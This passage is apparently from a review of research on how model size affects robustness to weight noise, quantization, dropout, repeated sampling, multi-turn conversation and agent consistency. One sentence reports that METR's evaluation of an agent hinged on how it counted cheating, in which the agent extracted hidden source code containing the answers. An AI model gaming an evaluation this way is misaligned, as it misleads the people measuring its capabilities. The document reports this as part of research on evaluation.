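*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes most of the growing damage to the learning-rate schedule rather than to more data. This is the same kind of detail that misled Kaplan and colleagues about the best model size. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. The 2025 paper repeated the experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With the cosine schedule, the damage again increased with the number of tokens. With a schedule that holds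 the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one.

Kumar and colleagues had also tried a linear decline in the learning rate on their 30-million-parameter model and still found the damage growing. But that schedule also lowers the rate throughout training, so it doesn't answer the objection. The Pythia checkpoints have a similar weakness because a later checkpoint from a single run has both more training and a lower learning rate. This criticism applies less to the benefit of model size at a fixed number of tokens, but it puts the value of the data exponent in doubt.

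Training at low precision makes a model less sensitive to later rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that low precision reduces what they call the effective parameter count, which should increase the damage from later rounding, but also forces the network to learn weights that tolerate rounding, and that the second effect was larger. In simplified form, the damage is proportional to the difference between the rounding noise at inference and during training, so only noise beyond the training level harms the network.

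Researchers still use the idea of an effective parameter count, although the numbers depend on the training method. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses it for models trained with very few bits per weight. *QuEST* (2025) fits it to models with 30 to 800 million parameters and reports stable training with a single bit. *QuEST* finds the best trade-off between size and precision at around 4 bits, whereas Kumar and colleagues had estimated 7 to 8.

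### Random noise in the weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random, normally distributed noise to the weights. They measured the damage as the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. For a given noise level, the damage always grew with the number of training tokens. With enough noise, the perplexity of the disturbed model first fell and then rose as the number of training tokens increased, and the rise started at fewer tokens when the noise was stronger.

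These runs also used a cosine schedule, so the learning-rate objection may apply to them. But Springer and colleagues let the rate fall to zero in every run, so they didn't compare finished models with unfinished ones.

They also analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$. It also exposes the network to noise in a new direction, which raises the loss by at least $2d\gamma^2 s$, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each weight. Learning the feature therefore makes the noisy network worse if $s$ is less than $2d\gamma^2$. With a width of 100 and a variance of 0.001, this threshold is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25, while the noise adds at least 0.10. For a feature of strength 0.1,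 the reduction is only 0.01 and the noise adds at least 0.02.

Other explanations for the growing sensitivity are more speculative. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network packs more information into each weight as training continues, or that features learned late depend on earlier ones, so damage to the early features spreads. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* points out that weights change a lot early in training and very little later. Rounding may do little harm to a network that still works while its weights are changing a lot, but later improvements may depend on small differences between weights.

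The width $d$ in the linear model complicates any comparison of sizes, because "the same noise" can mean the same standard deviation or the same percentage of the typical weight. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs of about equal size. If every weight receives noise with the same standard deviation, the noise in the total grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so a neuron with 1,024 inputs gets twice as much as one with 256. But wider layers usually have smaller weights, so noise set to a fixed percentage of the typical weight shrinks as the layer widens, and the disadvantage disappears. Springer and colleagues scaled their noise to the spread of the weights before training, which is closer to the percentage version. A different choice could make large models look more fragile.

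Springer and colleagues' experiments on released models again show that size matters relative to data. OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, performed worse after fine-tuning once its pretraining exceeded about 2.5 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it might decline later, since it had by then seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. Fine-tuning differs from random noise, but both change the weights, and the researchers found the same pattern for both in their small models.

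### Analogue chips

Analogue chips do multiplications inside the memory that holds the weights, which saves energy but introduces noise. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) distinguishes noise that enters once, usually during configuration, from noise that recurs during operation. One-off noise makes two chips loaded with the same model behave differently, but only recurrent noise makes a single chip change its answer from run to run. An experiment that adds random numbers to the weights once and then runs a whole test imitates one-off noise.

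*HPD* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of model size. It adds noise to the weights of several sizes of Mamba and Mamba-2, which are state space models that summarise the preceding text in a running state instead of using attention. In both families, the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, was the most sensitive to the noise. *HPD* concludes that having more parameters buffers a model against noise.

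The evidence for a buffer is weaker than it looks because *HPD* measures perplexity. Suppose noise raises the loss of two models by 0.2 each, from 3.0 to 3.2 in the small one and from 2.5 to 2.7 in the large one. Perplexity then rises by 4.4 in the small model but only 2.7 in the large one. Part of the apparent advantage of larger models may therefore come from their lower starting loss. Springer and colleagues' finding does not have this problem, because their models' starting perplexity fell while the damage rose.

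*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that larger models are more robust, perhaps because their layers are wider. The study grouped the weights of SmolLM2 and Llama models into a small number of shared values, then replaced those with random values in the same order. Doing this in just two blocks of layers raised perplexity to more than 100,000 times its normal level in all three models tested. The damage was far smaller when the new weights had the same mean and variance as the old ones, so most of it came from a shift in overall scale, which the normalisation layers pass on. Three models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of design, but the result shows that the damage can depend heavily on the type of noise.

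The effect of noise also depends on where it occurs. *HPD* found that the last blocks of its smallest Mamba model were the most sensitive, whereas *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* describes early layers as the sensitive ones in transformers. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) added noise to the stored attention data of earlier tokens in several language models and found that the first and most recent tokens of a text were especially vulnerable. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first position, which might explain part of this vulnerability, though the noise experiment did not test that.

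Few analogue studies include large models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that the earlier work on language models it reviews stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training small add-on matrices for it with noise present. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 78.9 per cent without noise to 75.3 at a noise level of 4 per cent and 67.7 at 6.7 per cent, the level used in training. Accuracy falls faster as the noise grows, so comparing two models at one noise level could miss a large difference at another. Because the test included only one model, it can't show whether size helped.

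The training recipe matters for weight noise too. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) found that training with SAM or with random noise in the weights can produce networks that withstand noisy weights. SAM worked less well when the disturbance was strong, but changing the strength during training helped. Rosso and colleagues found that SAM made disagreement under dropout grow with the amount of data, so a method that protects against noisy weights may not protect against dropped neurons.

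### Dropout in large language models

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) applied dropout to a language model built without dropout layers. Removing only 1 per cent of the outputs of the higher feed-forward sublayers lowered accuracy on CSQA, a test of common-sense questions, from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent. When small random numbers were added instead, accuracy was 70.8 per cent. The two disturbances may not have been equally strong, so the experiment does not prove that dropout is inherently more harmful. The paper suggests that dropout can remove an important unit entirely, whereas added noise only perturbs it.

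The 19 much smaller models in Caiado and Hahsler's benchmark lost less than two points on average at ten times that dropout rate. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but one would expect this contrast if training with dropout matters more than size.

It can be hard to find out whether a model was trained with dropout. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) applied Monte Carlo dropout to Llama 2 and Mistral, assuming that both were trained with it, and reported that the models confidently gave the correct first digit of large products. However, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* states that the LLaMA family has no dropout layers. If so, the agreement between repeated passes shows that the first digit was stable under dropout, not that the models were confident of it.

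*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether models of up to about 32 billion parameters could tell when their activations had been disturbed. It did not measure stability. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered "yes" at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and 96 per cent for added noise. The three exceptions were Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B, so size alone did not determine the result.

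### Two designs of matched size

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of generating text in models of similar size, using noise they had measured on real chips. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, cannot revise a token after writing it, so an error caused by noise affects everything that follows. A diffusion language model starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds, so it can postpone unclear tokens until more of the context is in place. On a cluster of 16 analogue chips, the diffusion models tolerated between 1.4 and 3 times as much weight noise as the autoregressive models.

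Evidence from Feng and colleagues suggests that the model tolerates noise better because it commits to tokens later. Their controlled tests ruled out the explanation that the noise averages out over the rounds. Using more rounds further narrowed the gap between the noisy and the noise-free model but slowed the answers.

The advantage is large compared with the likely effect of size. If damage rises with the square of the noise and falls with parameter count at the rate Kumar and colleagues found for rounding, a model trained on the same data would need about seven times as many parameters to tolerate 1.4 times as much noise. It would need about 600 times as many to tolerate three times as much. This is a crude extrapolation from small models and a different disturbance, but even a sevenfold increase is comparable to the difference between the smallest and largest models in many families.

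The comparison does not isolate architecture, because diffusion and autoregressive models differ in their training objective and in how they produce text, as well as in which positions each token can draw on. Feng and colleagues' explanation concerns the generation procedure, which a developer could in principle change without redesigning the layers. They also measured how well text quality held up under noise, not how stable the answers were.

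## Repeated runs of released language models and agents

Researchers can measure stability under token sampling by repeating a question, without access to the model's weights. Larger models do well on such tests when the answer is a single letter. Their advantage is much harder to find in conversations and in longer tasks with many actions.

### Multiple-choice questions

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran 18 open models ten times on one or both of two multiple-choice tests, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. (The paper counts 26 models because eight of them took both tests.) They treated a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten, whether or not that letter was right. These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a revised selection of MMLU questions with four options each:

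| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 46.5% | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 57.5% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B instruct | 64.0% | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0% | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.0% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
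| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 82.6% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The three largest models were consistent on nearly every question at the lowest temperature, and none of the small models was consistent on more than 79 per cent. This difference is not visible in average accuracy. Llama 3 8B's score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between runs, although the model was inconsistent on almost half of the questions.

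The three largest models are also all instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests, and this training has a large effect of its own on consistency. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version have the same architecture and size, but at a temperature of 0.3 the Instruct version was consistent on 79 per cent of questions, compared with 53 per cent for the base model. The share of questions with consistently right answers rose from 43 to 58 per cent, but the share with consistently wrong answers also rose, from 10 to 22 per cent.

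The experiment cut off most answers after three tokens, so consistency here depends mainly on how far the preferred letter's score exceeds the others. If a model is choosing between only two letters and their scores differ by 1, it has a 96 per cent chance of meeting the nine-in-ten standard at a temperature of 0.3, but only a 20 per cent chance at a temperature of 1. Training that only scaled up all the scores would have the same effect as lowering the temperature, making a model more consistent but not more accurate.

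Comparisons within the Granite family give conflicting results about size. On MMLU-Redux, the base model with 8 billion parameters was far more consistent than the one with 2 billion. On MedQA, a medical exam with five options per question, the smaller base model was slightly more consistent (49 against 40 per cent at the lowest temperature), and the two instruct versions tied at 75 per cent. The base models' accuracy on MedQA was only 27 and 35 per cent, where guessing would give 20, so some of their consistency may reflect a preference for one letter. The MMLU-Redux results for the 2-billion instruct version are identical to those of an 8-billion model, probably because of a copying error, so they can't resolve the conflict.

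Specialised training can raise consistency as much as a large increase in size seems to. Medllama3-v20, a medical model with about 8 billion parameters, was consistent on 96 per cent of MedQA questions, compared with 72 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that the larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions in training, and memorised answers are stable. Size probably helps with short answers, since the gap between the small and large instruct models is wide, but three large models from three families are too few to show how much.

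### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that always gives the same wrong answer can fail as often as one that gives a different answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these kinds of failure. They collect at least 30 answers to each question and divide the error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between runs:

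$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over all the questions. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when no mistake is consistent. Unlike the epistemic uncertainty that Rosso and colleagues measured, it requires knowing the right answer.

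The calculation is simplest for a task that a model either passes or fails. If it passes with probability $q$, its error is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. For SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Hägele and colleagues apply this version to each of the tests that check the model's code. For multiple-choice questions, their main version uses the logarithms of the probabilities, but they report the same overall pattern with other versions.

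A model's variance can fall while its share of the error rises. In this invented example, two models answer 100 pass-or-fail questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 20 | 82 |
| Questions right half of the time | 20 | 12 |
| Questions always wrong | 60 | 6 |
| Expected errors per run | 70 | 12 |
| Squared bias | 65 | 9 |
| Variance | 5 | 3 |
| Error-incoherence | 7% | 25% |
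| Expected answers that change between two runs | 10 | 6 |

The large model is more stable than the small one because fewer of its answers change. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is still more than three times as high because its consistent errors have fallen much faster than its inconsistent ones. On pass-or-fail questions, the expected number of changed answers is always twice the variance. Variance is therefore a better measure of a model's stability than error-incoherence.

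### Model size and question difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested size mainly with Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, using versions with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, which they used as a measure of difficulty because accuracy was lower on questions that took longer. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy.

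Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. The same pattern appeared on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest MMLU questions, but this was not true of Llama 3 models.

Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. For a single pass-or-fail question, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, $q(1-q)/(1-q)$, which equals $q$, the chance of passing. If a model improves from 10 to 50 per cent on a hard question, its error-incoherence on that question therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.5. On easy questions, a larger model gets most answers right every time, so those questions no longer contribute any error. The remaining error comes mostly from the few questions the model always gets wrong, so error-incoherence falls.

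The relationship is less exact for multiple-choice questions, where a guessing model can spread its answers over several wrong options. Success rates for individual questions would show how much of the trend the arithmetic explains. Even so, "larger models are more incoherent on hard questions" may largely mean that they have begun to get some of them right.

The variance in these experiments also comes from changes in the prompt, not only from token sampling. For each MMLU and GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each. A model whose answer depends on the examples would show variance even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so the measurements combine stability with robustness to prompt changes.

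### An artificial optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function here was bowl-shaped and had four variables. The training data paired positions with the correct next steps, all written as digits, and the models learned to predict the digits of each step. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

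The loss on the training task fell with model size along a clear power law, as a scaling law would predict. Larger models also ended up closer to the lowest point, but the bias of their final positions fell much faster than the variance. They therefore predicted the next step better, but a larger share of their error over thousands of steps was inconsistent, which the loss curve alone would not have shown.

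However, the experiment measures variance between paths from different starting points, not stability under random inference. The models used greedy decoding, so repeated runs from the same point should have been identical apart from rounding. Some of the smaller models also had low variance because they got stuck early.

### Reasoning length

The number of reasoning tokens a model used predicted error-incoherence better than its size did. Among the Qwen3 models, questions with similar reasoning lengths had nearly the same error-incoherence at every size. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. On SWE-bench, the runs with more actions showed the same difference.

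Longer reasoning may not be the cause of error-incoherence. A model may reason for longer in runs where it has taken an unusual approach or noticed a problem. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused error-incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

Hägele and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms but did not test either. The first is that small deviations add up over a long sequence unless something corrects them, much as noise can accumulate over the layers of a network. The second is that a system with very many possible states is difficult to make pursue one goal steadily, and that greater capability increases the number of states.

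The researchers predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents instead of the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The prediction depends on what counts as the right answer. Every task on which they measured bias had a clear target, and they acknowledge that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model improves. Low variance would then mean that the model reliably does the wrong thing.

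### Averaging several answers

Repeated sampling can reveal instability, and averaging the sampled answers can reduce it. If $E$ answers are independent, the variance of their average is $1/E$ times the variance of one answer, while the bias stays the same. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 67 per cent. Averaging eight answers lowers the variance to 0.005 and the error-incoherence to 20 per cent.

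Hägele and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's o4-mini. They drew 320 answers to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of size $E$, up to 32. The variance fell as $1/E$, as expected. A user of any model can therefore halve the variance by doubling the computation, which is a more dependable relation than any scaling law for parameters provides.

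The method does not correct consistent mistakes, and it requires answers that one can average or put to a vote. It also works poorly for actions in the world, because a program that has deleted a file cannot go back and try other approaches.

### Conversations over several turns

Randomness has more opportunities to change the outcome in a conversation than in a single reply, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems. The models received the instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns, with a second language model playing the user. They ran every combination ten times at a temperature of 1, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

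Unreliability here is the 90th percentile of an instruction's ten scores minus the 10th percentile, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models received the whole instruction at once, the more capable ones were more reliable. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest unreliability, and Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B had the highest. Some of this link is unavoidable, because a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

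When the instruction came in pieces, the advantage almost disappeared. Unreliability more than doubled on average, and all the models had a similar gap, of about 50 points, between their best and worst runs. Size made little difference to reliability, even though the models ranged from 8 billion to more than 300 billion parameters. Average performance also dropped by similar proportions. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5 per cent of its single-turn performance and Llama 3.3 70B kept 64.2 per cent.

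The measure is too coarse to rule out a moderate effect of size. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, unreliability is 100 for any instruction on which a model succeeds between two and eight times, so a model that succeeds eight times has the same unreliability as one that succeeds five times.

Laban and Hayashi trace the problem mainly to early guesses. The models tend to propose a full solution before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that first attempt. Two conversations that begin with different assumptions can end with very different answers, even though the user has supplied the same information in both.

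Lowering the temperature helped substantially only when the instruction came all at once. In a smaller follow-up experiment, lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o and from 16.0 to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini. At temperature 1, the smaller GPT-4o-mini was no less reliable than GPT-4o. When the instruction came in pieces, GPT-4o-mini did not improve and GPT-4o improved only slightly. Unreliability stayed around 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0.

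The simulated user chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it, so in many runs the model received somewhat different text, and its answers might have varied for that reason alone. The loss of accuracy has persisted beyond the models of 2025. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions and found that they did worse when the answer options arrived over several turns. The study compared accuracy but did not compare repeated runs.

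### Agents and outcome consistency

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. It may take dozens of steps, and users mostly care whether it succeeds at the end. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks requiring web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

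Each agent attempted every task five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

A task's consistency score is 0 if the agent succeeds half of the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that solves the same 60 per cent of tasks on every run therefore has a consistency of 1, whereas an agent with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task has a consistency of 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but a company could find out in advance which tasks the first agent can do.

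The score translates directly into the chance that two attempts at a task have different outcomes, which is half of one minus the consistency:

| True success rate | Consistency | Chance that two attempts differ | Average score from five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 18% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Five attempts are too few to measure a success rate exactly, and with the formula used, this imprecision makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.20 on average instead of 0. The published scores are therefore, if anything, slightly too high, yet Rabanser and colleagues still describe outcome consistency as low across all the models.

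Newer agents improved much more in accuracy than in reliability. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even in the newest models, outcome consistency did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

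Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail the same tasks every time. An agent that fails most tasks on every run gets a high consistency score, while a better agent that sometimes solves those tasks gets a lower one. If an agent's overall accuracy is 20 per cent, its consistency cannot be below 0.36, but at 50 per cent it can be as low as 0. An agent could therefore become less consistent as its accuracy rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

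One could separate these explanations by comparing agents of equal accuracy, or by counting how often each agent repeats a success on tasks it has solved once. The earlier preprint is unreliable on this question because readers found a mistake in its consistency calculation, which the published version corrects.

Developers have not disclosed parameter counts for these 15 models, so "smaller" here means a cheaper product such as GPT-4o mini or Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models differ from older ones in data, training and probably architecture as well as size. The results are therefore evidence about capability and release date, but they cannot show what would happen if a developer enlarged one model and changed nothing else.

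Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so sampling was not the main source of randomness. Much of the variation came from rounding and server load, or from changes in the environment, such as updated web pages. They expect agents to be less consistent at the higher temperatures that some developers recommend. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. The τ-bench average covers only 26 tasks, so a few unusual ones can move it. For example, if two tasks go from five successes to three, consistency falls by 0.07.

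Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a model that succeeds every time is automatically consistent. They agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

Forecasts of what agents will be able to do often rest on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve for the probability of success, which one can write as

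$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time. The 50 per cent horizon $h_{50}$ is the task length at which the curve predicts success half of the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is $h_{80} = h_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is the same for every model, both horizons grow at the same rate. If the curve gets flatter, the 80 per cent horizon falls behind.

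The gap between the two is wide. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's original figures for two OpenAI models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

From o3 to GPT-5, the 50 per cent horizon grew by 49 per cent and the 80 per cent horizon by 25 per cent. Two models are too few to show that the two trends differ, and METR says they are very similar. METR (2026) has since moved to a larger set of tasks and revised its estimates for 14 models, mostly within the original margins of error.

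Many users need a success rate above 80 per cent. If GPT-5's curve held at higher success rates, its 99 per cent horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Neither horizon measures stability. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a range close to its 50 per cent horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks must have been at least about 0.67, whereas an agent with an even chance on every task would score 0. Most of the uncertainty was about which tasks GPT-5 could do, rather than whether a second attempt would have the same result. However, METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90 per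 cent chance of success on a task has a 53 per cent chance of succeeding all six times.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes. This does not contradict Rabanser and colleagues, because an agent can complete longer tasks without becoming more consistent on those at the edge of its ability.

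The latest horizons are longer but less certain. METR warns that its existing tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new figures are a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

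Agents' success in everyday work has grown from a much lower level. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI says its agents complete 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks agents can do. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon (the task length at which its agents succeed 80 per cent of the time) grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

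A rough check using OpenAI's published percentages suggests that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons did not grow at the same rate. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the percentages for the two task lengths, each taken at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the later data. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the agents gained proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter.

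The calculation uses only two points for each date and extends the curve well below two hours, so the 80 per cent figures are particularly uncertain. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could flatten the curve even if the agents had improved equally at every kind of task.

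## Robustness to altered and hostile inputs

Many scaling studies disturb the input instead of the inference, for example by blocking part of a photograph or altering text to cause a mistake. Larger models often do better on such inputs, but part of their advantage comes from higher accuracy on ordinary inputs. Under deliberate attack, the advantage often appears only after suitable training.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

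Models that do well on familiar data usually do well on unfamiliar data too. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. One can therefore fit a line to the results of many models and use it to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on the original data.

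A larger model with higher ordinary accuracy sits further up this line, so it should do better on the shifted data even if size adds no robustness of its own. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed measuring what is left over, which they called effective robustness:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts on shifted data. Suppose the line predicts 50 per cent for models with 70 per cent ordinary accuracy, and 62 per cent for models with 80 per cent. Two models that match these predictions differ by 12 points on the shifted data, but both have zero effective robustness. A model with 70 per cent ordinary accuracy that scores 58 per cent on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 8 points.

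Kaplan and colleagues' results on web text and books fit this pattern, because larger models had lower loss on both and the gap stayed about the same. Search models may do worse. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank each document by how well its list matches the query's. They fine-tuned BERT models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on web searches, then tested them on 18 datasets from other fields. Loss on these datasets fell as a power law in parameter count.

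What Liu and colleagues call a scaling law for robustness describes performance on unfamiliar data, which also improves when a model gets better at everything. Size had a stronger effect on familiar searches. In their joint fit for size and data, ten times as many parameters cut the size-dependent part of the loss by 58 per cent on familiar data, but by only 21 per cent on a mixture of unfamiliar and hostile data. Larger models performed better on both, but probably not because they were less affected by the change in data. More training data helped more with unfamiliar searches.

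### Random changes to tokenisation

A tokeniser normally splits a given text into tokens in only one way, although other splits would spell the same text. "Robust" might be a single token, or "rob" followed by "ust". Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models randomly chosen splits of the same prompts in 27 languages. This is close to random inference, because the network's input varies at random while the text stays the same.

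They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on MLQA, a question-answering test, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column below multiplies the two before it, so it is approximate:

| Test | Model | Score with normal tokens | Relative loss with random splits | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | 4B | 47.6 | 14.65% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 8B | 58.1 | 12.00% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 14B | 65.3 | 10.84% | 7.1 |
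| MGSM | 4B | 44.3 | 21.09% | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 8B | 45.9 | 19.95% | 9.2 |
| MGSM | 14B | 45.3 | 16.21% | 7.3 |

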